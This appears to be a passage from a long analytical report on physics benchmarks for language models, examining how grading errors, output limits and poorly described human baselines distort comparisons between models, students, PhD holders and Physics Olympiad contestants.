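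The best partial-credit score by an open-weight model rose from 44.3% in 2025 to 93.4% in 2026, a gain of 49 points. About 30 of those points came from DeepSeek-R1 scoring higher in the second paper, although the model had not changed. Better models account for the other 19 or so.

### What changed between the versions

Zhao and colleagues made at least four changes that could move a score:

- **References.** They corrected the reference answers of 245 of the 1,034 problems they released.
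- **Problems.** They removed 263 problems in all, 75 of them for confirmed defects, and dropped the parts of other problems that had no checkable answer.
- **Grading.** In 2025 a program looked for the final answer inside a box that the model had to draw around it. The program compared this answer with the reference using SymPy, a computer-algebra library, and GPT-4o took over when SymPy failed or found no match. In 2026 the LLM judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, replaced both, and it could accept an answer from the model's closing statement if the answer section lacked one.
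- **Output limit.** The limit for thinking models rose from 10,240 tokens to 65,536.

The 2025 paper has clear examples of why the first and third changes were needed. At least three of the six failed solutions it uses to illustrate the models' weaknesses contain mistakes by the benchmark's makers.

One problem asks how much relativity shifts the ground-state energy of a particle of mass m in a harmonic oscillator with frequency ω. The leading correction to the kinetic energy is −p⁴/(8m³c²), so the shift is

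ΔE = −⟨p⁴⟩/(8m³c²).

In criticising GPT-4o's solution, the team correctly gave the average ⟨p⁴⟩ as ¾(mħω)². Substituting this gives

ΔE = −(3/32)(ħω)²/(mc²),

but the reference answer has 15/32 instead of 3/32. GPT-4o's answer, with 1/8, was wrong too, but a model that solved the problem correctly would also have failed.

Another problem asks for a proof that a certain magnetic field obeys Maxwell's equations in empty space, which requires its curl to be zero. The open-weight model InternVL2.5 found a curl of zero, matching the reference solution, but the team listed this as an error and gave a non-zero curl as correct. In a circuit problem, they wrote that Qwen2-VL-72B had misread a 0.5-ohm resistor as 3 ohms, but the response they printed uses 0.5 ohms, and its three currents (0.59, 0.12 and 0.47 amperes) match the reference.

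These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often such mistakes occurred. The 245 corrected problems are a better guide.

The 2025 grader could also accept wrong answers. In one case the team disclosed, the reference was hc/(λ + δ) = E and the expression being checked was hc²/(λ + δ) = E, which is wrong by a factor of c. The program kept only what followed the equals sign, compared E with E and passed the answer. Zheng and colleagues also found biases in how physics graders of that period handled units, simplification and precision.

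### Why thinking models gained most

A thinking model that reaches the token limit while still working gets no credit, even for parts of the problem it had already solved. Models that answer in a few hundred tokens are not affected.

In 2025 the team noticed that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often exceeded the limit, but treated this as a weakness of the models. In one of their six examples, a problem about the electric field at the surface of a dielectric sphere, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the relevant relation between displacement, field and polarization, considered Gauss's law, and kept reasoning until its output ended without an answer. The team classified this as "excessively long reasoning chains".

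The 2025 token limit was low for DeepSeek-R1. On *PhySense* (2025), another physics benchmark, the model used about 8,000 tokens per problem on average. With a plain prompt, its average exceeded 10,240 tokens for five of the 19 problem types. If its answers to qualifying-exam problems were about as long, the limit would have cut off a substantial minority of them.

Experiments on mathematics problems show the effect directly, though with much tighter limits. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the limit. Two versions of the model trained to reason more briefly used about as many tokens as the limited model but scored 61.0% and 62.3%. The loss of accuracy therefore came from stopping the model partway, since short reasoning could still reach the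 right answers. Similarly, in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a limit of 1,024 tokens cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 72.2% to 53.5%, while models without long reasoning stayed fairly stable.

Even a 65,536-token limit is sometimes too low. Qwen3.5-9B, a thinking model from 2026, failed 208 of the 794 test problems in the new version and reached the limit on 41 of those.

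### Separating the causes

The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different sets of problems, and the team changed several things at once, so no calculation can divide the gains exactly. The effect of the faulty references does have a rough ceiling, however. After the initial removals, 1,109 problems remained. The team later corrected the reference answers of 245 of these and removed 75 others as defective, which leaves 789. Suppose that in 2025 a model got no credit at all on the other 320. This is harsh, because a faulty problem often had only one wrong reference among several. DeepSeek-R1's 2026 score would then become

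74.1 × 789/1,109 = 52.7%.

That is still eight points above the 44.3% it scored in 2025. The same calculation gives 35.7% for QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 12.1%, and 41.0% for the distilled DeepSeek model, which scored 6.8%. Faulty references can't explain the thinking models' low scores in 2025, even on this extreme assumption.

The corrections to the reference answers might explain the other models' scores. The calculation gives 2025 scores of 28.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and 27.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, slightly below the actual 31.5% and 28.7%. The token limit for these models did not rise to 65,536, so their gains of nine or ten points give a rough idea of the effect of the other changes. A strong model would gain more from the same corrections, because more of its correct answers would have been marked wrong against faulty references.

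The output limit probably explains most of the remaining difference for the thinking models, but some of it must have another cause. The distilled model scored 6.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.3% under the same limit, a gap that is hard to explain by the limit alone. On college-level SciBench problems, *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) reported similar scores for the two models, 72.4% for the distilled model and 75.9% for DeepSeek-R1. A likely explanation is that the 2025 program failed to find many of the distilled model's answers, for example because they were not in a box.

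Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have had the same trouble, although it is not a thinking model. It scored 1.0% in 2025, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 16.4%. In 2026 the larger model scored 20.8% and the smaller one 15.7%, which is a much more plausible order.

Regrading the original 2025 responses with the 2026 references and judge would show how much of the gain came from grading. A second run with the old token limit would measure the effect of length.

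### How much of the 2025 gap was real

Part of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models came from which ones were tested, and that part remains in 2026. On the new version, 13 of the 28 open-weight models still score below 20% in partial credit. The 2025 test included no comparably weak proprietary models.

Among models without long reasoning, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Qwen2.5-Math-72B by only 2.5 to 6.2 points in 2025. The same grader scored all four models against the same references, so the errors probably affected them about equally. The three proprietary models also had to attempt the problems with figures, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

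The large gaps between thinking models came mostly from how they were measured, and a second benchmark from early 2025 supports this. In *PhysReason*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,200 problems from university entrance exams and physics competitions, using a language model to extract and compare the answers. They checked this method by hand on 1,000 responses and found it over 98% accurate. QwQ-32B scored 45.9% and o1-mini 30.5%, whereas in the 2025 version of PHYSICS o1-mini had led QwQ-32B by 43.6% to 12.1%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.8%, slightly ahead of o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which scored 53.3%.

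PhysReason is also an imperfect check, because its problems are below graduate level and its grader, DeepSeek-V3, comes from the same developer as DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested. About four-fifths of the problems have diagrams, which text-only models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini received as written descriptions. Even so, a reversal of this size between QwQ-32B and o1-mini is hard to reconcile with the 2025 PHYSICS scores.

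The 15.6-point lead of o3-mini over DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest part of the gap to judge, because Zhao and colleagues did not rerun o3-mini or any other proprietary model from 2025. The gains of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B give a rough guide to what o3-mini might have scored on the 2026 version. If it had gained as many points as they did, it would have scored 69% or 70%, below DeepSeek-R1's 74.1%. If its score had risen in the same proportion, it would have scored 77% to 81%, a lead of three to seven points.

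Both estimates assume that o3-mini lost no points to the output limit in 2025. The team could not check this because OpenAI does not publish the full reasoning of its models, and any such losses would mean o3-mini's true score was higher. The available evidence therefore suggests that the true lead was well under 15.6 points, but it can't show which model was better.

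## Human scores from recruited test-takers

Four benchmarks have scores from people recruited to solve the problems. On three, all in physics, people beat the best model of the time by 10 to 25 percentage points. On the fourth, a set of multiple-choice science questions called GPQA, a model overtook PhD holders in 2024, and the leading models now score more than 25 points above them. The test-takers ranged from secondary-school students to PhD holders, and as far as the published descriptions show, none worked under the conditions of a real qualifying exam.

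### Ten problems per expert in PHYSICS 2025

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that human experts scored 70% to 80%, but their paper describes the test in only two sentences. They gave each expert ten randomly chosen problems and "adequate time". They did not report how many experts took part, what the experts specialised in, what tools they had or who graded them. The appendix on the people involved covers only the seven undergraduates who prepared the problems. They also call the experts' problems "similar tasks", so the problems may not have come from the test set.

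Because each expert attempted only ten problems, the number of experts matters a great deal. An expert with a true success rate of 75% would get seven or eight out of ten only about half the time. Five such experts would attempt 50 problems in total, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, and ten experts would give a margin of about 8.5 points. Partial credit would narrow these margins somewhat. The best model, o3-mini, scored 59.9%, which is 10 to 20 points below the experts' range. If there were only a few experts, luck could account for a good part of that gap.

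The benchmark's faulty reference answers may also have lowered the experts' scores. A solver who made no mistakes but got no credit on the 320 of 1,109 problems that the team later corrected or removed would have scored 71%. The actual maximum was higher, because many faulty problems also had correct reference answers, but errors in the benchmark probably account for some of the experts' missing 20 to 30 points. How many depends on the grader, since a physicist marking by hand might have noticed a wrong reference answer that a program would miss.

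For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's 90.4% on the 2026 version does not show that models have overtaken these experts. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which the old output limit probably did not affect, gained nine or ten points between the versions. If the experts had gained as much, their partial-credit scores would be roughly 80% to 90%, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though this estimate is very rough. The 2026 version no longer includes the claim about human experts.

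### Physics students on PHYBench

Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) described their test-takers much better in *PHYBench*. They recruited 81 undergraduates from Peking University's School of Physics, 50 of whom were gold medallists in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Each student received eight problems, and the team collected 559 valid answer sheets. The students got 61.9% of the answers right, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The best model in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 36.9%.

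The problems range from school exercises to Olympiad difficulty, with some undergraduate material, and each has a single formula as its answer. For example, one asks for the tension in the top string of a set of hanging balls, and the answer is 2mg + 4mv₀²/l. Most of the students had trained for years on problems like these. The comparison therefore tests models against very good problem-solvers on a familiar kind of problem, and it gives little information about doctoral-level physics.

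Chance cannot explain a 25-point gap, because the 95% margin on the difference is about 6 points. Answers from the same student are related, so the true margin is a little wider, but it would have to be about four times as wide to cover the gap.

The study's second score gives a wrong formula up to 60 points out of 100 if its structure is close to the reference. The students scored 70.4 on this measure and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.5. The students were right more often, but based on the two sets of figures, their wrong answers were about as far off as Gemini's, earning about 22 points on average compared with about 20 for the model.

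Qiu and colleagues also report that the upper quartile of the students' scores was 71.4%, or five right answers out of seven. The average student had just under seven valid answer sheets. Even if every student had the same ability and a 61.9% chance of getting each problem right, the upper quartile would be five out of seven. The study therefore cannot show how much better the best students were than the average one.

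The students also helped choose the problems. The team started with 757 candidates and kept 500 after the students commented on clarity, ambiguity and whether each problem had only one solution. Removing problems that confused the students would tend to raise their score on the rest. The models also benefited from an earlier stage, when reviewers looked at answers from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 and reworded each problem until the models consistently interpreted it as intended.

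A rough calculation limits how much the students' part in the selection could have mattered. Eighty-one students with eight problems each would produce 648 answer sheets, 89 more than the study counted. If all 89 were failures on problems that the team later dropped, the students' accuracy over the whole 648 would be

0.619 × 559/648 = 53.4%,

which is still well above Gemini's score. The published account of the selection is incomplete, however. Because 648 answer sheets cannot cover 757 problems, either the students attempted more problems than the baseline counts or the team judged some problems that no student had tried.

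The description of the baseline gives no time limit and does not mention calculators, books or software. It also omits how the students' answers got into the grading program, which reads formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and gives zero to any answer it cannot read. If somebody typed up the students' answers, the formulas were probably readable, while some models lost credit for bad formatting. The program also marked some correct model answers wrong, as in the rope problem described earlier. The 25-point gap in 2025 was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

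### The best of two or three students on PhysElite

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, collected 11,586 Olympiad-style problems from the training materials of 15 prize-winning secondary-school students in China. The best of the 18 models they tested, xAI's Grok 4.2, got 33.7% of the answers right, compared with a human baseline of 48.5%. The people the paper calls "human experts" were secondary-school students who had trained for physics competitions.

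Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) graded every response, and their grades were averaged. They graded the final answer, then gave each step of the solution 1, 0.5 or 0 to produce a process score. The table shows both scores as percentages for the students and selected models.

| Test-taker | Answer | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Students, best of two or three | 48.5 | 65.2 |
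| Grok 4.2 | 33.7 | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| o3-mini (no diagrams) | 26.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open-weight) | 20.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 25.0 |

Process scores are higher than answer scores throughout, because a solution can go wrong late and still contain many correct steps. The graders' process scores were fairly reliable. In a check of 800 responses, their average differed from a human expert's score by 6 to 13 points out of 100, depending on the subject, and the difference was largest in optics.

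According to the paper's appendix, some scores come from archived first attempts that the team found in students' training records and regraded. For problems without an archived attempt, fifteen additional students worked alone, with a scientific calculator but no books, for up to 45 minutes per problem. They skipped any problem they remembered seeing. None of the students in the baseline had supplied training materials for the benchmark.

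Each student contributed about 2,000 responses on average. At 45 minutes per problem, that could take up to 1,500 hours, so most of the responses probably came from the archives. The paper gives no time limit or rules for the archived responses.

### How much the best-of-several rule adds

Two or three students answered each problem, and Xu and colleagues kept only the highest score. The students' 48.5% is therefore close to the share of problems that at least one of two or three people could solve, the human equivalent of pass@2 or pass@3. Each model's score is instead an average over a Chinese and an English version of every problem, which is equivalent to mean@k.

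The effect is easy to estimate if the attempts are independent. Suppose one student solves a problem with probability p. The chance that at least one of k students solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and setting this equal to the published score gives

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.485.

On this assumption, a single student would have scored 28.2% if two students attempted each problem and 19.8% if three did. Either score would be below Grok 4.2's and at best level with Claude Opus 4.6's.

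However, the attempts were not independent, because some problems are much harder than others and students will often fail a problem that another student failed. A second attempt therefore adds less, so the single-student score must be closer to 48.5%. The table shows the single-student score, in percent, for several values of the correlation between two students' results on the same problem. The column for three students also assumes that the problems' difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions.

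| Correlation between students | Two students per problem | Three students per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 36.9 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 48.5 | 48.5 |

A single student would match Grok 4.2's 33.7% if the correlation between students' results on the same problem were about 0.34 with two students per problem, or about 0.57 with three. The problems range from ones that take a few short steps to the hardest in international competitions, so the correlation is certainly above zero, and values like these are plausible. The study therefore doesn't show whether a typical student in this group was better or worse than the best model. The average score across all the students' responses would show this, and Xu and colleagues must have that figure, since they scored each response before choosing the highest.

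Differences in access to tools also make the comparison harder. The models had no calculator and could not run code, while at least fifteen of the students had a calculator. In a separate test on 400 problems, Xu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python up to three times per problem, and its answer score rose by 15.0 points, about the same as the 14.8-point gap between the students and Grok 4.2. The gain over the whole benchmark would probably be smaller, because those 400 problems had a higher share of numerical and equation answers than the full benchmark.

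### Reasons to doubt PhysElite's model scores

The models rank in an odd order. OpenAI's o3-mini, which cannot accept images, scored 26.2% without the diagrams. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model almost a year newer, scored 24.0% with them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.8% with them. The appendix on the human baseline does not explain this, and the one on evaluation settings gives the prompts but does not state the output length limit or reasoning-effort setting. A low output limit hurt thinking models badly in PHYSICS 2025, and something similar may have happened here, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to check.

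The totals also do not match the scores by subject. Weighting the scores in the five subjects by the number of problems in each gives 31.6% for Grok 4.2 instead of the published 33.7%, 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 28.1%, and 47.6% for the students instead of 48.5%. These differences are small and would slightly widen the gap between the students and the models, but the paper does not explain them.

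Some of the problems are hard to grade from a written answer. One asks the solver to build a spectrometer from a CD, measure how a light-sensitive resistor responds to different colours and plot the result. The reference answer gives the temperature of a lamp's filament, about 2,940 K, and a remark that correcting the curve requires Planck's formula. Qualitative conclusions make up 1,331 of the reference answers.

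Xu and colleagues audited 800 random problems and found no errors in transcription, translation or the steps of the solutions. This is surprising, because a similar process in PHYSICS 2026 changed the reference answer in nearly a quarter of problems. The results probably differ because the two checks looked for different things. The PhysElite auditors compared each problem with the scanned original and looked for gaps and inconsistencies in the solution, but they did not solve the problems again, so they could easily have missed mistakes in the original source. Any such mistakes would have lowered the scores of both models and students.

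Xu and colleagues also classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers. About two-thirds came from errors in setting up the problem, such as misreading the physical situation (31%) or applying the wrong law (25%). Algebra accounted for 18%. The students did best in optics, at 57.3%, while nearly every model had optics among its worst subjects. Most models also did worse on medium problems than on hard ones, while the students' scores fell steadily as difficulty increased. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models on competition problems, which resemble the hard problems more than the medium ones. If so, the gap between people and models depends heavily on the problems' style as well as their difficulty.

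### PhD holders on GPQA

GPQA (Rein et al., 2024) is the only one of the four benchmarks with test-takers who clearly had graduate training. It has 448 four-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear errors they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

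Random guessing would give 25%. If a test-taker knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest, a score of 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% corresponds to knowing 53%.

Most comparisons with models use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. The original experts score 100% on Diamond by construction, so their results are no use as a baseline. Their 65% score is no use either, because it comes from the full set. People still often quote it beside Diamond scores, as Artificial Analysis does on its public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

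When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to the Human Progress news report *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The drop from the original experts' 100% shows how much a human score can depend on who chose the questions. The new experts were not necessarily worse, because some questions were in the set partly because the original experts had guessed correctly.

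In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond with one attempt per question, about eight points above the experts. If each question had one expert answer, the 95% margin on that difference would be about 8.6 points, so the lead was at the edge of what chance could produce. OpenAI did not report how many experts took part, how long they had or what they could use. It also said the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect.

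o1 scored 92.8% in physics, its best subject, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Physics makes up about 43% of Diamond, or 86 of its 198 questions, judging by these scores and GPT-4o's scores in the same subjects. The experts' published score covers all three sciences together, so there is no published human physics score to compare with o1's.

Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra leads the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 96.3%, missing about seven questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* had a top score of 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and the company has stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores have little room to rise. The gap of more than 25 points over PhD holders is too large for sampling error to explain, and models would still lead if the human score were off by a fairly large amount. However, the questions have been public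 for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The format also limits what the gap means for physics. Qiu and colleagues looked at two GPQA physics questions and found that they mainly tested factual knowledge. One is about a depolarizing channel, which is a standard model of noise in a quantum computer. The question supplies four operators that describe the noise and asks what happens to the state ρ of a quantum bit. Substituting the operators gives

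E(ρ) = (1 − 3p/4)ρ + (p/4)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ),

where p is the strength of the noise and X, Y and Z are three standard operations on the bit. This formula is not among the four choices. Two of the choices contain ρ², which a process of this kind cannot produce. In a third, the coefficients add up to 1 − p/4, but they have to add up to 1 because they represent probabilities. The remaining choice has coefficients of 1 − p and p/3, which match the correct formula if p now stands for three-quarters of its old value.

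On a multiple-choice question, a test-taker can reach the answer by elimination, without doing the calculation. A qualifying exam would ask for the formula itself, with no choices to check it against. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the two formats differ in difficulty. It scored 71.5% on the multiple-choice GPQA, writing about 6,300 tokens per question, and 25.0% on PHYBench, writing about 10,600.

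### What a comparable baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. Most of its rules on human baselines apply equally well to physics. Under the standard, a report should describe the test-takers and how they were recruited, give statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the models', and describe the conditions they worked under. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025) for the point that developers' reports commonly claim a model is "above human average" without defining the humans.

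The table shows what the descriptions of the four physics and science baselines include. The GPQA column covers the experts OpenAI recruited.

| | PHYSICS 2025 | PHYBench | PhysElite | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | "human experts", number unknown | 81 physics undergraduates | competition-trained secondary-school students | PhD holders, number unknown |
| Problems per person | 10 | 8 | about 2,000 | unknown |
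| Time | "adequate" | unknown | 45 minutes for new attempts, unknown for archived ones | unknown |
| Tools | unknown | unknown | calculator for new attempts | unknown |
| Payment or reward | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Attempts that count | unknown | all valid answer sheets | best of two or three | unknown |
| Grading | unknown | same two measures as the models | same three LLM judges as the models | multiple choice |
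| Human score | 70–80% | 61.9% | 48.5% | just under 70% |
| Best model at the time | 59.9% | 36.9% | 33.7% | 77.3% |

STREAM deals with the quality of reporting, but a fair comparison also requires human test-takers and models to work under similar conditions. The evidence above shows how much each condition can matter.

On GPQA, experts in the field beat skilled people from outside it by 31 percentage points, even though the outsiders could search the web. Expertise also varies within physics. An astronomer who passed a qualifying exam twenty years ago may do worse on quantum mechanics than a second-year doctoral student who has just revised for one, so anyone reporting a human baseline for exam problems has to specify which kind of expert took the test. Recent exam candidates are the natural choice for measuring exam skill, and working specialists for measuring research skill.

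PhysElite's 45-minute limit may have lowered students' scores on long problems, much as an output limit can lower a model's. MIT's qualifying exam allows 75 minutes per question. Access to tools also matters, since running code raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 15 points on a subset of PhysElite. It is sensible to give tools either to both sides or to neither, but the two designs measure different things. Giving both sides tools is closer to real work, where physicists use computers.

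None of the four descriptions mentions payment or any other reward for a good score. Doctoral students may lose their place if they fail a qualifying exam, so they prepare for months. A volunteer with ten problems to do in an afternoon has much less reason to persist with a long calculation. Weak incentives would lower the human score and make the models' lead look larger than it is.

The best-of-several rule on PhysElite may have raised the students' score by anywhere from 0 to 29 points. The rule is legitimate if the aim is to measure what a small group can do, but the models then need the same number of attempts, with the best one chosen by the same method.

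The same grader should grade the human and model answers without knowing which are which. People whose answers form the baseline should not help choose the questions, because that can inflate the human score, as the drop from 100% to 70% on GPQA Diamond shows.

A recent study outside physics, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), meets most of these conditions. It measured how well models design experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of these experts attempted each of the eight tasks. The experts had the same limits as the models (40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall) and gave instructions to the same programming assistant. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

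Jaffe and Sherburn also kept only the best expert attempt on each task, while each model's score is an average over six runs. This favours people, as it does on PhysElite. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat the experts, needing about 2.3 times less computing to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The bias towards people makes that finding more convincing. On PhysElite, people were ahead, and the same bias could have produced their lead.

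A comparable study of qualifying-exam problems would be affordable. If people get 80% of such problems right and a model gets 90%, 200 answers from each side would be enough to detect the gap, because the 95% margin on the difference is about 7 points. Twenty recent exam candidates could supply the human answers by solving ten problems each, though the margin would then be a little wider because answers from the same person are related. At MIT's rate of 75 minutes per problem, they would work 250 hours in total. University physics departments already collect answers like these every year from students who have prepared for the exam and have a strong reason to do well.

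## Human scores from real examinations and Physics Olympiads

People who sit a real examination have usually prepared for months, and official markers grade their working as well as their answers. Their scores should therefore be a better human standard than those of volunteers, such as the students who took the PHYBench and PhysElite problems. But the main studies of university physics exams marked answers only from models. The best direct comparisons come from Physics Olympiads, whose contestants are still at secondary school. On the 30-point theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, the best models of the time scored 5 to 8 points below the top contestant. Within a year, newer models had caught up with that contestant on the same paper.

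### What a qualifying-exam pass mark means

The only human figure left in PHYSICS 2026 is the pass mark of a PhD qualifying exam, which Zhao and colleagues put at 40% to 70%. This is the lowest score a department will accept from a student early in a doctorate, not the average student's score or an estimate of what a professor would get. It also depends on the exam's difficulty, so a department that sets very hard questions may pass students at 40%.

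Exam marks also include credit for incomplete solutions, which strict accuracy does not. Suppose a student solves a share s of equally weighted problems completely and earns a fraction c of the marks on the others. The total mark is

M = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (M − c)/(1 − c).

A student who passes with 60% and averages 40% on unfinished problems has completely solved only a third of the paper.

GPT-6 Astra's strict accuracy of 90.4% would clear any of these pass marks if the markers accepted its working. A much weaker model, with a strict accuracy of about 33%, might also pass some of the exams. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model matches an expert, because the pass mark doesn't show how far above it an expert would score.

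### University exam questions marked by people

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, from University College London, followed several generations of models from late 2024 to late 2025. It used 30 questions arranged like an undergraduate exam, with ten each in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Each model answered every question three times through its ordinary web interface. Human markers accepted any valid method but gave no credit for a correct number reached through flawed steps.

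The table gives the percentage of marks earned. The last three models answered a subset of 18 questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Access | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electro-magnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 85.2 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
| o1 | proprietary | 90.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 97.9 | 98.5 | 89.0 |
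| o3-mini-high | proprietary | 99.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | proprietary | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | proprietary | 99.4 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 100.0 | 97.7 | 96.6 |

DeepSeek's open-weight models scored about as well as the proprietary ones. Over all 30 questions, DeepSeek-V3 earned 95.5% of the marks and o3-mini-high 96.4%. By late 2025 the questions were too easy to separate the leading models.

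A few questions account for many of the lost marks. On one about an induced current, almost every early model scored 10 out of 11 because it calculated the flux correctly but got the direction of the current wrong. On another, which required reading a circuit diagram, the first two generations of models scored between 12% and 15%. The team later wrote 15 new questions that were impossible to answer without their diagrams. Gemini 3.0 Pro earned full marks in two subjects and 96.3% in the third, quantum mechanics. DeepSeek-V3.2 could not be tested because it did not accept images.

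*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) uses older results on 771 questions from Durham University exams held between 2018 and 2022, covering ten modules up to advanced condensed matter physics and theoretical astrophysics. GPT-3.5 had answered 355 of the questions and GPT-4 the other 416. The 22 academics who had set the questions marked the answers and gave them an average of 52.0%. Durham does not publish the solutions, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them.

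These scores show how people mark models' work at university level, but neither study compared them with the marks of students who answered the same questions. The London paper cites earlier research in which models outscored most students in controlled exams, but it has no student marks of its own.

### The International Physics Olympiad

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is an annual competition for secondary-school students, and each country can send up to five. In 2026 it had 381 contestants from 87 countries, according to The Pioneer's *India tops International Physics Olympiad 2026 with 5 gold medals* (2026). Contestants take a theory paper and an experimental paper on separate days and have five hours for each. The theory paper has three problems worth 10 points each, and a marking scheme divides the points among many small steps. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold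 medal, according to Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*.

The Olympiad syllabus matches a first-year undergraduate physics course, covering mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics and special relativity, so an Olympiad can't test graduate quantum mechanics or statistical physics. But students must still find a method without hints and carry it through a long calculation, which is part of what makes qualifying exams hard. The three theory problems of 2025 averaged about five pages and five figures, and many of their parts depended on earlier ones. The problems are new every year, and hundreds of highly motivated students attempt them on the same day.

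### Medal thresholds

The *HiPhO* benchmark (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) tested 30 models on 13 Olympiad papers from 2024 and 2025, excluding experiments and questions that required a drawing. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. For the seven papers with an official marking scheme available, it also graded the steps, and each problem received the higher of the two scores.

The table compares three of the models with the top contestant and the gold threshold on four of the 2025 papers. PanMechanics, a regional contest for younger students, is scored out of 100, and the others are scored out of 30.

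| Competition | Top contestant | Gold threshold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 29.2 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| European | 27.0 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Asian | 30.0 | 23.3 | 27.9 | 27.0 | 25.4 |
| PanMechanics | 62.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 65.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold level on 12 of the 13 exam papers and GPT-5 on 11. The best open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, each reached it on eight. No model reached gold on the European paper, which included optics problems whose figures contained essential information. Models did worst in optics overall, where none scored above 55%.

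A gold-level score on the IPhO theory paper is hard to define because medals also depend on the experimental paper. Yu and colleagues, in *HiPhO*, put the 2025 gold threshold at 19.7 points, based on medallists' theory scores. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, put it at 23.4, also from the official rankings. The lower number may be the lowest theory score of any gold medallist and the higher one a typical score, which would fit the result in *HiPhO* that 21 of the 37 gold medallists beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 22.7. A model with 22 points would therefore get gold by the first threshold and silver by the second, although most gold medallists scored higher on theory.

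### Open-weight models trained for Olympiads

Open-weight models soon matched the best medal count in HiPhO. *P1-VL* (2026) covers the P1 models, trained from Qwen3 specifically for physics problems, and a later version that accepts images. The largest model of each type earned 12 golds and one silver, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-235B, the earlier model of the same size, earned eight golds, four silvers and one bronze.

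The image version averaged 39.3 points over the 13 papers, compared with 37.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, regional contests marked out of 100 dominate that average. The open-weight model scored 21.0 on the IPhO 2025 paper, still behind Gemini. Huang points out that the groups that produced HiPhO and the P1 models overlap heavily. The P1 developers also used the same kind of automatic grading. The medal counts are good evidence that open-weight models had reached the level of 2025's proprietary leaders on Olympiad problems. They are weaker evidence about general ability in physics, since the developers trained the models for this kind of problem.

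### Who marks the paper

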